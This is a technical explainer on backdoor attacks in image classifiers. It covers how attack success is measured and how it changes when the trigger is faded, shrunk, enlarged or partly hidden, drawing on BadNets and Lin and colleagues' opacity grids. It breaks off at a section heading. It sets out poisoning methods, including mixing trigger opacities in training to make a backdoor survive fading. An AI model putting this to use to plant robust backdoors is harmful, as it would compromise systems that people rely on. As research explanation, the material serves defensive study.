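# Backdoor attack success when the trigger is partial, faded or transformed

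## What a backdoor trigger is and how its success is measured

A backdoor attack hides a rule in a neural network during training. The network responds normally to ordinary inputs, but when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, it gives an answer that the attacker chose beforehand. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, a pair of glasses on a face or a word in a sentence. In *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) trace the idea in neural networks to 2013 and its rapid growth to a few papers from 2017.

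Most experiments since then have used the same trigger in training and in testing. In practice the match is seldom exact. Lin, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Training-Inference Trigger Intensity in Backdoor Attacks* that light, distance and image compression can change a trigger before it reaches the network. Here, the planted trigger is the exact trigger in the training data, and an altered trigger is a version of it that has been changed by test time, deliberately or not.

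### Classifiers, poisoning and backdoors

An image classifier takes a picture, computes a score for each label on a fixed list, and returns the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, often millions of them, so that the correct label scores highest for as many training pictures as possible. CIFAR-10, a standard collection for testing classifiers, has 60,000 colour images, each 32 pixels square, and ten labels: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing, with exactly 1,000 test images for each label.

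An image classifier depends on whoever supplies its training pictures and labels. Data poisoning means inserting harmful examples into that training data. Conventional poisoning lowers the network's overall accuracy, which its owner can notice. A backdoor attack has a narrower aim, such as making the network label any picture "truck" when a small white square sits in the bottom right corner. "Truck" is then the target class. Suppose that 2,500 of the 50,000 training images carry the square and the label "truck", whatever they show. The frogs, ships and dogs in this group have only the square in common, so the easiest way for the network to fit their labels is to link the square to the truck class. The network must still tell frogs from ships to fit the other 47,500 images, and a large network has enough capacity to learn both tasks.

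In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) tested backdoor attacks on MNIST, a collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They used two triggers, a single bright pixel and a small bright pattern, both in the bottom right corner, which they had checked was dark in every normal image. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false one. With the single-pixel trigger, the backdoored networks failed to give the attacker's label on at most 0.09% of triggered images. Their error on normal images was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an honestly trained network.

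The same study has an early example of an altered trigger. To train a backdoored road-sign detector, the researchers digitally pasted yellow squares onto pictures of signs, scaling each square to its sign but not adjusting for the sign's angle. They then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. This shows that a trigger doesn't have to match its training version pixel for pixel, though one photograph is little evidence of how much change triggers tolerate in general.

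Backdoors differ from adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes calculated to fool a network that nobody has tampered with. An adversarial change normally works only on the image it was computed for, while a backdoor trigger works on almost any image because the network saw the trigger during training.

### How a trigger enters an image

A single formula describes most image triggers. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, write it for each pixel and colour channel; in short form it is

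x' = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Here x is the original image, Δ is the trigger pattern and x' is the resulting image. The mask m has one value from 0 to 1 for each pixel. Where m is 0, the original pixel is unchanged, and where m is 1, the trigger replaces it. Values in between mix the two. Opacity is the value of m inside the trigger.

Suppose one pixel has a brightness of 40 and a trigger pixel has a brightness of 240, on the usual scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white).

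- At opacity 1.0 the result is 0 × 40 + 1 × 240 = 240. Nothing of the original remains.
- At opacity 0.5 the result is 0.5 × 40 + 0.5 × 240 = 140, halfway between the two.

The trigger changes a pixel's value by x' − x = m·(Δ − x). Halving the opacity halves this change, from 200 to 100 in this example. The change also depends on the original pixel, so the same trigger at opacity 0.5 adds only 20 to a bright pixel of 200. The same opacity therefore makes the trigger conspicuous in some images and barely visible in others.

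The mask m can describe both an opaque patch and a faint overlay. For a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, m is 1 at nine positions and 0 at the remaining 1,015 of a CIFAR-10 image. For a full-image overlay, m has the same low value everywhere, perhaps 0.1. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, used such an overlay, a cartoon of Hello Kitty blended into photographs of faces. They also used opaque glasses, with the mask at 1 on the glasses and 0 elsewhere. They defined a combined version too, with both a shape and an opacity. With some of these triggers, around 50 poisoned images added to a collection of about 600,000 face images were enough for a success rate above 90%.

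The mask also gives a rough measure of the trigger's size. Wang and colleagues add up its values, so an opaque square of 4 by 4 pixels has a size of 16. An overlay at opacity 0.1 covering a whole CIFAR-10 image has a size of about 102, although a person might overlook it.

### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

The attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs that the network assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of normal test inputs, without a trigger, that it labels correctly. Both numbers are needed to judge an attack. If the target class were "truck", a CIFAR-10 classifier that labeled every image "truck" would have an attack success rate of 100%, but its clean accuracy would be 10%, too low for anyone to use it.

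A network with a working backdoor scores high on both attack success and clean accuracy. In an MNIST test by Wang and colleagues, with a white square as the trigger, attack success was 99.90% and clean accuracy was 98.54%, compared with 98.88% for a network trained on clean data. Lin and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell by less than 2% across a wide range of trigger types and strengths. If a network still handles normal images well, a fall in attack success when the trigger is altered is more likely due to that change than to general damage to the network.

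Researchers count success in different ways. Chen and colleagues accept a label only if the network gives it a probability above 0.85, and treat anything lower as "not sure", so a weakened trigger could produce the attacker's label and still fail their test. They also report the success rate with a wrong trigger, such as a different pair of glasses, which should be 0% if the backdoor is specific to the planted one. For that measurement, they exclude images that truly belong to the target class. Whether a study excludes these images makes a large difference when success rates are low.

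### The floor rate

The floor rate is the attack success rate measured for a trigger that has no effect, and it is seldom zero.

On CIFAR-10, the attack success rate can be 10% even when the trigger has no effect. Suppose a classifier is right 93% of the time, the target class is "truck", and all 10,000 test images carry an ineffective trigger. The classifier correctly labels 930 of the 1,000 real trucks. It mislabels 7% of the other 9,000 images, which is 630, and if these mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels available for each image, 70 of them are labelled "truck". The total is 1,000 out of 10,000, or 10%. Lin and colleagues describe a rate of about 10% as a "random guess", but the network may be classifying the images quite well, unaffected by the trigger.

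The floor depends on how common the target class is in the test set, so it varies between datasets. Lin and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB (German traffic signs) and CelebA (celebrity faces). They divided CelebA into eight classes by combining three yes-or-no attributes (smiling, mouth slightly open, heavy makeup). The table compares their lowest success rates, from triggers too weak to work, with the rate expected if all classes were the same size.

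| Dataset | Classes | Rate if classes were equal | Approximate floor rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST | 10 | 10% | 9.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 10% | 10% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 2.3% | below 1% |
| CelebA | 8 | 12.5% | 28–30% |

The two rates that differ from the equal-class rate probably do so because class sizes are uneven. Some traffic signs are much rarer than others, and some combinations of facial attributes are much more common. An attack success rate of 28% would therefore mean that a trigger partly works on CIFAR-10 but has no effect on CelebA.

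Studies that leave target-class images out of the count have a much lower floor, because only the classifier's mistakes remain. A success rate of 1% in one of these studies can therefore mean the same complete failure as 10% in a study that includes those images. This probably explains the results in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), which reported success of 1.1% on one network and 0.8% on another, not 10%, when mirroring the test images disabled a patch trigger on CIFAR-10. The paper does not say that the target class was removed, but the networks' error rates are consistent with it. The first network labelled 91.0% of normal mirrored images correctly. Its 9.0% of errors, spread over nine wrong labels, would put 1.0% of images in any given class. The same calculation gives 0.7% for the second network.

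Measured rates above the floor need a similar correction. If R is the measured rate and f the floor, the trigger has moved roughly (R − f) / (1 − f) of the remaining images into the target class. On CIFAR-10, where the floor is 10%, a rate of 55% means that the trigger worked on half of the remaining images. On CelebA, where the floor is 28%, the same rate means that it worked on about 38% of them.

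### How a trigger can change between training and test

Li and colleagues distinguish a trigger's location from its appearance. They define location as the position of the bottom right corner of the smallest box around the trigger, and appearance as the colours and arrangement of the pixels inside that box. A finer division helps when comparing experiments, and text triggers need a separate category.

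| Alteration | Difference from the planted trigger | An everyday cause |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The pattern is fainter or stronger | Dim light or glare on a sticker |
| Size | The pattern fills fewer or more pixels | A camera farther away or closer |
| Covering | Part of the pattern is hidden | A leaf or a hand in front of it |
| Position | The pattern is elsewhere in the frame | A different camera angle |
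| Flip | Left and right change places | Software that mirrors photographs |
| Scale | The whole image shrinks or grows, trigger included | Resizing to fit the network's input |
| Wording | Other words stand in for the trigger phrase | Paraphrase or translation |

Changing a trigger's opacity, size, position or how much of it is covered can leave the rest of the image unchanged. A flip or a change of scale usually acts on the whole image after the trigger has been added, and may also make the pictured object harder to recognise, so clean accuracy then needs to be measured on images that have gone through the same change. JPEG compression does not fit neatly into any row, because it discards fine detail and adds small artefacts. Text has no pixels to blend, so the formula does not apply directly, and researchers need another way to measure how far a new phrase is from the original trigger phrase.

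A real photograph often combines several of these changes. A sticker photographed from farther away looks smaller, has less contrast and may sit in a different part of the frame. Laboratory studies tend to vary one property and hold the others fixed, as Lin and colleagues do. This shows which property caused a fall in attack success, but makes the tests less realistic.

### Tolerance and the shape of the decline

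The two things to find out for each alteration are how faint, small or displaced a trigger can become before attack success falls to its minimum, and whether that fall is gradual or sudden.

Opacity, size and signal amplitude are all forms of trigger strength, which an experimenter can vary in measured steps. The transition range is the span of trigger strength over which attack success rises from near its floor to near 100%. For example, two backdoors on CIFAR-10 could both score 100% at opacity 1.0 and 10% at opacity 0.1. The first might gain about ten points with each 0.1 increase in opacity, while the second stays at 10% up to opacity 0.4 and reaches 100% by 0.5. Testing only at opacities 0.1 and 1.0 would not distinguish them, but lowering opacity from 1.0 to 0.9 would reduce the first's success by about ten points and leave the second's unchanged.

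Distinguishing such cases requires measurements at many intermediate strengths, which Lin and colleagues made for opacity. Wang and colleagues searched trained networks for any pattern that would activate the backdoor, rather than weakening a planted trigger, and found working triggers smaller than the planted ones.

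## Fading the trigger: attack success at lower opacity

Fading is the simplest alteration to measure because one number, the opacity, describes how much of the trigger remains. Studies before 2025 mostly tested a few faded versions of a trigger. In a study that appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, Lin and colleagues varied the opacity in steps, both in the training data and at test time. Their results show how far a trigger can fade before it stops working, and how much of that tolerance comes from the training data.

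### One network for every strength

The researchers picked a series of strengths for each trigger, usually nine. For each strength, they poisoned a separate copy of the training set and trained one network on it. They tested every network on images carrying the trigger at each of the strengths. Nine strengths give a grid of 81 success rates for one trigger on one dataset. Each row shows how one network responds as the trigger fades, and each column compares the networks at the same test strength.

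Lin and colleagues did this for seven published attacks, with 13 triggers between them, on MNIST, CIFAR-10, GTSRB and CelebA. Some of the triggers change the whole image instead of adding a pattern, for example by compressing it heavily or slightly bending its lines.

| Attack | Trigger | Strength setting | Range, weakest to strongest |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | White square | Opacity | 0.2 to 1.0 |
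| BadNets | Small picture of a bomb, a flower or a Pokémon | Width in pixels | 2 to 10 (CelebA: 8 to 24) |
| Blended | Hello Kitty or random noise over the whole image | Opacity | 0.01 to 0.3 |
| SIG | Wave pattern over the whole image | Amplitude | 4 to 20 (CelebA: 8 to 40) |
| BppAttack | Fewer colours | Colour depth | 8 to 0 |
| Compress | JPEG compression | Image quality | 90 to 10 |
| WaNet | Slight warping | Amount of warping | 0.4 to 2.0 |
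| Styled | One of three photo filters | Share of the filtered image in the mix | 0.1 to 1.0 |

The poisoned images made up 5% of the training set (2,500 images on CIFAR-10), or 10% for CelebA. The network was ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image classifier, except on MNIST, where a much smaller network was enough.

Feng, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lilith* that the grid covers only preset strengths of a single trigger. They tested a wider family of altered triggers, and most earlier attacks lost more of their success than the attack they had designed for such triggers.

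### A white square fading from full opacity

The table follows the white square on all four datasets, for networks trained at opacity 1.0.

| Test opacity | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | GTSRB | CelebA |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.8 | 99.5% | 99.8% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| 0.7 | 97.0% | 94.4% | 98.3% | 99.1% |
| 0.6 | 84.4% | 62.3% | 91.9% | 86.1% |
| 0.5 | 46.5% | 22.0% | 64.7% | 42.3% |
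| 0.4 | 15.7% | 11.2% | 25.3% | 30.2% |
| 0.3 | 10.3% | 10.1% | 1.3% | 30.0% |
| 0.2 | 9.9% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 29.9% |

On CIFAR-10, reducing the square's opacity by a fifth barely changes the attack success rate. As opacity falls from 0.7 to 0.4, success drops by 81 percentage points, with nearly half of that drop between 0.6 and 0.5. At 0.3, the square has practically no effect, although a person could still see it in many images.

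The other datasets follow the same pattern, but their results differ at half opacity. After correction for the floor, which is about 30% for CelebA here, the half-faded square moved about 18% of the remaining CelebA images into the target class, compared with 41% on CIFAR-10, 13% on MNIST and 65% on GTSRB.

Steps of 0.1 are coarse for a fall this steep. On MNIST, Lin and colleagues also tested opacity in steps of 0.05, using a 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner as the trigger. For the network trained with the trigger at opacity 1.0, success was 93.5% at opacity 0.6, 87.3% at 0.55, 76.8% at 0.5, 59.0% at 0.45, 37.2% at 0.4, 19.6% at 0.35 and 12.0% at 0.3. Success fell by no more than 22 points in any one step, so there is no single opacity at which the backdoor stops working for all images.

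The opacity at which attack success declines can also shift between runs. At opacity 0.5, attack success is 76.8% in the finer grid but 22.0% in the main MNIST experiment. On CIFAR-10, another white-square run gives 91.6% at opacity 0.7 instead of 97.0%. At opacity 0.5, two runs with 10% of the training images poisoned gave 51.3% and 75.8%, against 46.5% in the main experiment. Results from the middle of the decline can differ by 20 or 30 points between runs of much the same experiment. Results near the ends are more stable. At opacity 0.3, the three CIFAR-10 runs all lie between 10% and 12%.

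Attack success at lower opacity also depends on the network's design. Lin and colleagues trained eight kinds of network on the opaque square, again with 10% of the images poisoned. At test opacity 0.5, success ranged from 43.6% to 82.8% for seven of them. The eighth was SimpleViT, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into tiles and compares them with one another. Success on SimpleViT was 99.6% at opacity 0.5 and 70.2% at 0.2. Two of the other seven networks also have transformer parts, so the type alone does not explain the result. The researchers attributed it to SimpleViT's much larger size, but they tested no other network of that size.

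### Faint overlays and wave patterns

An overlay trigger is faint even before it is faded. At opacity 0.2, the Hello Kitty picture covers the whole image but changes each pixel by at most 51 of the 255 brightness levels. A CIFAR-10 network trained with the overlay at 0.2 assigned 99.4% of test images to the target class at that opacity, 84.6% at 0.15, 21.1% at 0.10 and 11.9% at 0.07. At half strength, the same overlay succeeded on 15.8% of test images on MNIST and 45.6% on GTSRB.

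The SIG attack adds smooth stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave, and the amplitude is the height of that wave. For a CIFAR-10 network trained with the trigger at amplitude 20, attack success was 96.5% when tested at amplitude 20, 82.4% at 16, 58.9% at 14, 38.7% at 12, 19.8% at 10 and 12.5% at 8.

To compare the three triggers, the transition range is defined here as starting at the opacity where the trigger moves 10% of the images not already classified as the target class into that class, and ending where it moves 90%. With CIFAR-10's floor of 10%, these points correspond to measured success rates of 19% and 91%. Linear interpolation between the measured points gives the following estimates.

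| Trigger | Training strength | 10% moved | 50% moved | 90% moved | Transition range as a share of training strength |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White square | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 41–65% |
| Hello Kitty overlay | 0.2 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 47–86% |
| Wave pattern | 20 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 17.9 | 49–90% |

Attack success falls over a much narrower range of opacity for the overlay (0.08) than for the square (0.24). Losing 0.1 in opacity barely affects an opaque square but makes an overlay trained at 0.2 largely ineffective. Relative to training strength, however, the square has the narrower range. It can lose about a third of its strength before success drops noticeably, while the overlay can lose only about a seventh and the wave a tenth. All three have almost no effect at 40% of their training strength.

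Lin and colleagues also trained YOLOv5, a program that finds and labels objects in photographs, on the Hello Kitty overlay at 0.2 opacity. As the overlay faded, the attack kept more of its success than it did on image classifiers, succeeding 82.1% of the time at 0.15 and 53.0% at 0.10. In *A4O* (2025), attack success for three types of trigger, including an overlay and a warp, also declined as the trigger weakened, then dropped severely once it became very weak.

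### Why a stronger trigger usually works and a weaker one does not

Strengthening a trigger has a very different effect from fading it, as an earlier experiment had suggested. Li and colleagues trained two kinds of network on CIFAR-10 with an opaque square of 3 by 3 pixels, some black (value 0) and the others mid-grey (128). They poisoned 25% of the training images, according to *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2020), a longer version of the same study. At test time they left the square in place and changed only the grey pixels, to values between 0 and 255. Attack success fell sharply as these pixels became darker, but hardly changed as they became brighter.

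That test kept the square opaque but reduced the contrast inside its pattern, which disappears when the grey pixels reach 0 and the whole square is black. Weakening the trigger this way had much the same result as lowering its opacity. Li and colleagues concluded only that attack success is sensitive to the trigger's appearance, and thought the exact relationship was hard to describe from one simple experiment.

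Chen and colleagues also saw an effect in the same direction in 2017, when they blended a random pattern into photographs of faces. When they trained with 1,154 poisoned images at opacity 0.2, the attack success rate was 14.2% at test opacity 0.1, 93.2% at 0.2 and 100% at 0.5. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry relied on this effect in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (2019), where they trained with a faint trigger and also measured success with the trigger at full strength.

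The grid by Lin and colleagues tests both directions systematically. These are some of its rows for the white square on CIFAR-10.

| Training opacity | Tested at 0.2 | Tested at 0.4 | Tested at 0.6 | Tested at 1.0 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.2 | 13.3% | 19.5% | 22.9% | 25.9% |
| 0.3 | 89.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.5 | 42.7% | 99.3% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| 0.7 | 10.6% | 82.4% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
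| 0.9 | 10.4% | 22.0% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| 1.0 | 9.9% | 15.7% | 84.4% | 100.0% |

A network trained on a square at 0.3 opacity responds to an opaque square every time, but a network trained on the opaque square does not respond to one at 0.3. The other triggers show the same asymmetry. With the Hello Kitty overlay, training at 0.1 opacity and testing at 0.2 gives 99.8% attack success, while the reverse gives 21.1%. With the wave pattern, training at amplitude 10 and testing at 20 gives 96.5%, the same as training and testing at 20, while training at 20 and testing at 10 gives 19.8%.

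In the column for test opacity 0.4, success jumps from 19.5% to 99.8% as the training opacity rises from 0.2 to 0.3, then declines to 15.7% as it rises further. Training at 0.4 gives 99.5%, slightly less than training at 0.3, so matching the training trigger to the test trigger is safe but unnecessary. Lin and colleagues call success with test triggers stronger than the training trigger generalization, and failure with weaker ones overfitting.

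The way the network is trained explains most of this. It sees images with no trigger, which is opacity 0, and images with the trigger at one fixed opacity, and it can separate the two groups with any cut-off between those opacities. A stronger trigger lies further beyond the cut-off, so it works without extra training. A weaker one may fall below the cut-off, because no training image showed a half-faded square with the target label.

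If this picture is right, the cut-off should rise with the training opacity, and it does in the CIFAR-10 results. The halfway point, the opacity at which the square moves half of the remaining images into the target class, is about 0.18 for a network trained at 0.4 and about 0.40 for one trained at 0.8. A square at 0.3 therefore works on the first network, with 95.6% success, but fails on the second, with 14.4%. Across the eight networks trained at 0.3 or above, the halfway point is always between 45% and 54% of the training opacity, roughly midway between the two groups of training images. For the Hello Kitty overlay it is higher, at 63% to 72% of the training opacity for networks trained between 0.1 and 0.3. The halfway point is therefore not near half the training opacity for every trigger, but with both triggers, networks trained at a higher opacity need a more opaque trigger to activate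 the backdoor.

The neurons most involved in the backdoor also respond more strongly as the test trigger becomes more opaque.

A stronger trigger sometimes works less well. EfficientNet B0, another image classifier, scored 99.3% when trained and tested at opacity 0.2, and 100% at test opacity 0.4, but only 62.0% at 1.0. The same kind of network trained at 0.3 scored 100% at every higher opacity. On CelebA, a network trained with one of the photo filters at a strength of 0.2 scored 99.9% at that strength and 41.6% with the filter at full strength. The two networks trained at 0.2 had seen only a very faint trigger paired with the target class. A much stronger trigger can evidently change an image so much that the learned rule no longer applies. This happens more often with patches that grow in size and so cover new pixels.

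Lin and colleagues also tested the asymmetry physically, using translucent pink plastic sheets instead of a digital overlay. Sheets more opaque than the training trigger activated the backdoor, but fainter ones did not. The attack was generally less successful than with digital triggers.

### When the training trigger is too faint to learn

The network trained at opacity 0.2 fails for a different reason from the others in the table. It never properly learned the link between the square and the target class. Tested at 0.2, it scores 13.3%, about as low as the 9.9% of the network trained at 1.0. But the network trained at 1.0 reaches 100% when the square is fully opaque, so it has a backdoor that the square at 0.2 was too weak to activate. The network trained at 0.2 reaches only 25.9% with the same fully opaque square.

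Attack success often rises abruptly once the training trigger is opaque enough for the network to learn. In the finer MNIST grid, training at opacity 0.05 had no effect. With an opaque test square, training at 0.10 gave 35.5% attack success, and training at 0.15 gave 93.8%.

The opacity at which this limit falls depends on the rest of the training. With the trigger at 0.2 opacity in both training and testing, raising the share of poisoned CIFAR-10 images from 5% to 10% raised attack success from 13.3% to 70.7%. A faint trigger has little influence on any one image, but more poisoned examples can make up for that. Chen and colleagues found a similar effect with the Hello Kitty overlay at a training opacity of 0.02. At a test opacity of 0.1, success rose from 37.3% with 115 poisoned images to 94.0% with 1,154.

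The lowest opacity that works also depends on the dataset and the network. With a white square at opacity 0.2, training failed only on CIFAR-10, and success was above 98% on the other three datasets. On CelebA, a Hello Kitty overlay at opacity 0.01, which changes each pixel by fewer than three brightness levels, moved nearly half of the remaining images into the target class. CelebA images have 16 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images, and the CelebA training set contained over 16,000 poisoned images, so it is unclear whether the image size or the number of poisoned images made such a faint trigger learnable.

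Among the eight kinds of network trained with 10% poisoning, attack success with the trigger at 0.2 opacity in both training and testing ranged from 24.6% for VGG-16, an older image classifier, to 99.8% for SimpleViT. Near the lowest opacity that works, success also depends partly on chance. Training at 0.3 opacity gave 98.7% success in the main CIFAR-10 experiment, but only 11.8% in a separate series of networks in the study trained with a white-square trigger. Lin and colleagues attribute such fluctuations with weak triggers to unstable training.

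### Training on two opacities at once

The asymmetry suggests a way to test whether the training data determine a backdoor's tolerance: add some fainter triggers to the training set and see whether the cut-off falls. Lin and colleagues did this with the white square on CIFAR-10. They kept the share of poisoned images at 10%, giving half of these a square at opacity 0.1 and the other half a more opaque one. They scored each network by its lowest success rate over all test opacities from 0.1 to 1.0.

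Training on the best mixture of opacities raised this worst-case success to 92.77%, from 10.61% for training on a single opacity. The abstract by Lin and colleagues attributes the 92.77% to a mixture of opacities 1.0 and 0.1, but the detailed results give it for 0.7 and 0.1. The mixture of 1.0 and 0.1 reached 66.98%, the lowest of the seven mixtures listed. The 10.61% baseline also excludes the networks trained on the faintest squares. One of these, trained at opacity 0.2, had a worst case of 16.2%, which is still so low that the comparison barely changes.

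Even the weakest of these mixtures is informative, because there are separate results for both of its components. All three networks in the table were trained on the same number of poisoned images.

| Test opacity | Trained at 1.0 only | Trained at 0.1 only | Trained half at 1.0, half at 0.1 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1 | 10.3% | 11.6% | 67.0% |
| 0.3 | 10.8% | 12.0% | 90.0% |
| 0.5 | 51.3% | 12.9% | 96.3% |
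| 0.7 | 99.6% | 14.3% | 99.0% |
| 1.0 | 100.0% | 16.4% | 100.0% |

When all the trigger squares in the training data were at 0.1 opacity, the network failed to learn the trigger and hardly reacted even to an opaque square. When the training data also included opaque squares, half as many faint images were enough to make a square at 0.1 work two times out of three. The network could therefore detect the faint square, but did not learn to do so from faint squares alone. The opaque squares probably establish the link between the pattern and the target class, and the faint ones then lower the opacity at which the trigger works.

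At test opacity 0.3, the attack success rate is 10.8% for the network trained on opaque squares and 90.0% for the one trained on the mixture. The gap is far larger than the variation between runs at this opacity, and the two networks differ only in how opaque half of their poisoned images were. How much fading a white-square backdoor survives therefore depends on the trigger opacities in the training data and cannot be predicted from the pattern alone.

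## Shrinking or covering the trigger

A faded trigger keeps every pixel in its place, but a trigger can also lose pixels, in ways that are easy to confuse. A sticker photographed from farther away appears smaller, with the whole pattern on fewer pixels. A sticker behind a leaf loses part of its pattern, while the visible part keeps its size and position. A trigger made of several separate marks may appear with only one of them. That single mark works much better if the network learned the marks one at a time rather than together, although it looks the same in both cases.

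### Smaller copies of the whole trigger

Lin and colleagues varied the width of three small pictures (a bomb, a flower and a Pokémon) in the same way as they did opacity. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, where images are 32 pixels wide, for networks trained with the pictures at width 10.

| Test width | Share of original area | Bomb | Flower | Pokémon |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 100% | 97.8% | 98.1% | 99.9% |
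| 9 | 81% | 92.3% | 89.7% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 64% | 94.6% | 86.0% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 49% | 59.9% | 56.3% | 92.3% |
| 6 | 36% | 64.3% | 34.3% | 72.7% |
| 5 | 25% | 16.4% | 17.1% | 27.9% |
| 4 | 16% | 15.1% | 12.6% | 19.7% |
| 3 | 9% | 11.4% | 10.9% | 12.0% |

At width 8, the trigger pictures have lost about a third of their area but still succeed on at least 86% of test images. At width 5, they mostly fail. By linear interpolation, the bomb moves half of the remaining images into the target class at width 5.8, the flower at 6.9 and the Pokémon at 5.6. At those widths, the pictures have lost between half and two thirds of their area.

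The bomb declines unevenly as it shrinks, doing slightly better at width 6 than at width 7, and better at 8 than at 9. The dip at width 9 appears in six of the nine networks that Lin and colleagues trained on the bomb, so chance in training is an unlikely cause. Resizing is a more likely one, because shrinking a picture to a few pixels means redrawing it, and at some widths the result may resemble the original less than it does at the next smaller width.

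The effect of shrinking a trigger picture can depend on the dataset. At half its training width, the bomb succeeded on 62.6% of test images on MNIST but only 1.8% on GTSRB. The flower, also at half width, succeeded on 11.6% of images on MNIST and 42.8% on GTSRB.

Size shows the same asymmetry as opacity. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on the Pokémon at width 4 responded to a width-8 copy in 98.9% of images, while one trained at width 8 responded to a width-4 copy in 41.3%. Lin and colleagues also photographed real stickers of different sizes at different distances. Stickers that appeared larger than the training trigger could activate the backdoor, and smaller ones failed.

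A training trigger can be too small to learn, just as it can be too faint. When the trigger had width 3 in both training and testing, success on CIFAR-10 was 13.4% for the bomb, 54.6% for the flower and 96.1% for the Pokémon. Enlarging the bomb to width 10 at test time raised its success only to 28.9%. The pictures differ in both colour and shape, so these results don't show which made the Pokémon easier to learn.

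### When a larger copy works less well

Making a trigger larger can make an attack less successful, but making it more opaque rarely does. The clearest cases come from CelebA, whose images are 128 pixels wide. The table gives results for networks trained at width 8, including results for a white ring and a fan-shaped flower, two shapes that Lin and colleagues added later to investigate the effect.

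| Test width | Flower | Bomb | Pokémon | Ring | Fan |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 98.7% | 99.9% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 95.1% | 99.9% |
| 12 | 37.2% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 33.4% | 99.9% |
| 14 | 31.1% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 45.3% | 99.5% |
| 16 | 28.8% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 28.5% | 50.6% |
| 18 | 28.8% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 28.4% | 40.5% |
| 20 | 28.8% | 72.7% | 98.2% | 28.5% | 31.6% |
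| 24 | 29.1% | 34.1% | 99.6% | 28.4% | 42.4% |

About 28% of CelebA images are classified as the target class even without the trigger, so the flower at width 12 moves only about one in eight of the remaining images into that class. At width 16 the flower has no effect, although its area is four times that of the flower in the training data.

Lin and colleagues attribute these failures to a lack of overlap. Enlarging a patch moves its edges and colours onto new pixels. If the large copy shares little with the small one where they overlap, it lacks the features the network learned from the small one. A ring is an extreme case, because doubling its width moves it onto almost entirely different pixels. By contrast, a fan that grows outward from a fixed corner still covers most of the smaller fan.

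The results for the ring and the fan fit this account. After training at width 8, the ring failed at width 12, but the fan kept working up to width 14. The difference was larger after training at width 12. The fan succeeded on at least 94% of images at every larger size, while the ring dropped to 61.8% at width 20 and 28.3% at width 22.

Overlap probably doesn't explain the whole result. A network trained on the bomb at width 8 scored 98.9% at width 18, but one trained at width 10 scored only 40.0%, even though its trigger should overlap more with the larger copy. Differences between training runs may explain this. The evidence for the Pokémon's tolerance on CelebA is also limited, since no test there enlarged it more than threefold. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on the Pokémon at width 3 scored 96.1% at that width and 48.1% at width 10.

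Some patches work less well when they are too large as well as when they are too small. A CelebA network trained on the flower at width 16 had an attack success rate of 28.4% at width 10 and 81.6% at width 12. The rate was almost 100% from width 14 to width 20, then fell to 95.5% at width 22 and 51.1% at width 24. A sticker like this could therefore be less effective when the camera is too close or too far away.

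### Hiding part of the trigger

Experiments that hide a measured share of a trigger appear to be rare. Face recognition would suit them well, since hair or a hand can easily cover part of a trigger such as a pair of glasses. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested several physical triggers on face-recognition networks. Most succeeded more than 90% of the time, and one succeeded 58% to 85% of the time, depending on the network. But these figures compare different whole triggers, so they give little indication of how much of a given trigger can be hidden before the attack fails.

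The closest thing to a direct test comes from federated learning, in which each participant trains a copy of a shared network on its own data and sends the changes to a server, which averages them into the shared network. An attacker who controls a few participants can plant a backdoor by training on poisoned images. Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, planted backdoors this way with a trigger of four short bars near the top left corner. On CIFAR-10 each bar is six pixels wide and one pixel high, so the trigger has 24 pixels.

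In one set of networks, every poisoned training image carried all four bars. Lian and colleagues then tested each network with every combination of one to four bars. Showing only one bar hides 75% of the trigger. The median ratio of the best single bar's success rate to the whole trigger's was 0.19. At that ratio, a network that responded to the whole trigger in 95% of images would respond to its best single bar in about 18%.

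The ratio varied with the dataset and the network. It was 0.04 for a simple network on MNIST and 0.30 for both networks on CIFAR-10. Lian and colleagues exclude images that already belong to the target class, so there is no 10% baseline to subtract. Results for the shrunken pictures looked similar. At a quarter of their original area, the pictures moved between 7% and 20% of CIFAR-10 images from other classes into the target class.

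The attack weakened less when fewer bars were missing. In 57 of the 60 networks trained on all four bars, the full trigger worked at least 80% of the time. In each of those 57, at least one partial set of bars worked on more than 20% of images, but no single bar worked on as many as 80%.

Removing a bar reveals the original image beneath it, whereas covering it with a leaf or a finger would add new colours, which might disturb the network further or happen to resemble the missing part. The ratio is also for the best of the four bars, so a bar left visible by chance would usually do worse.

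### Training on separate pieces

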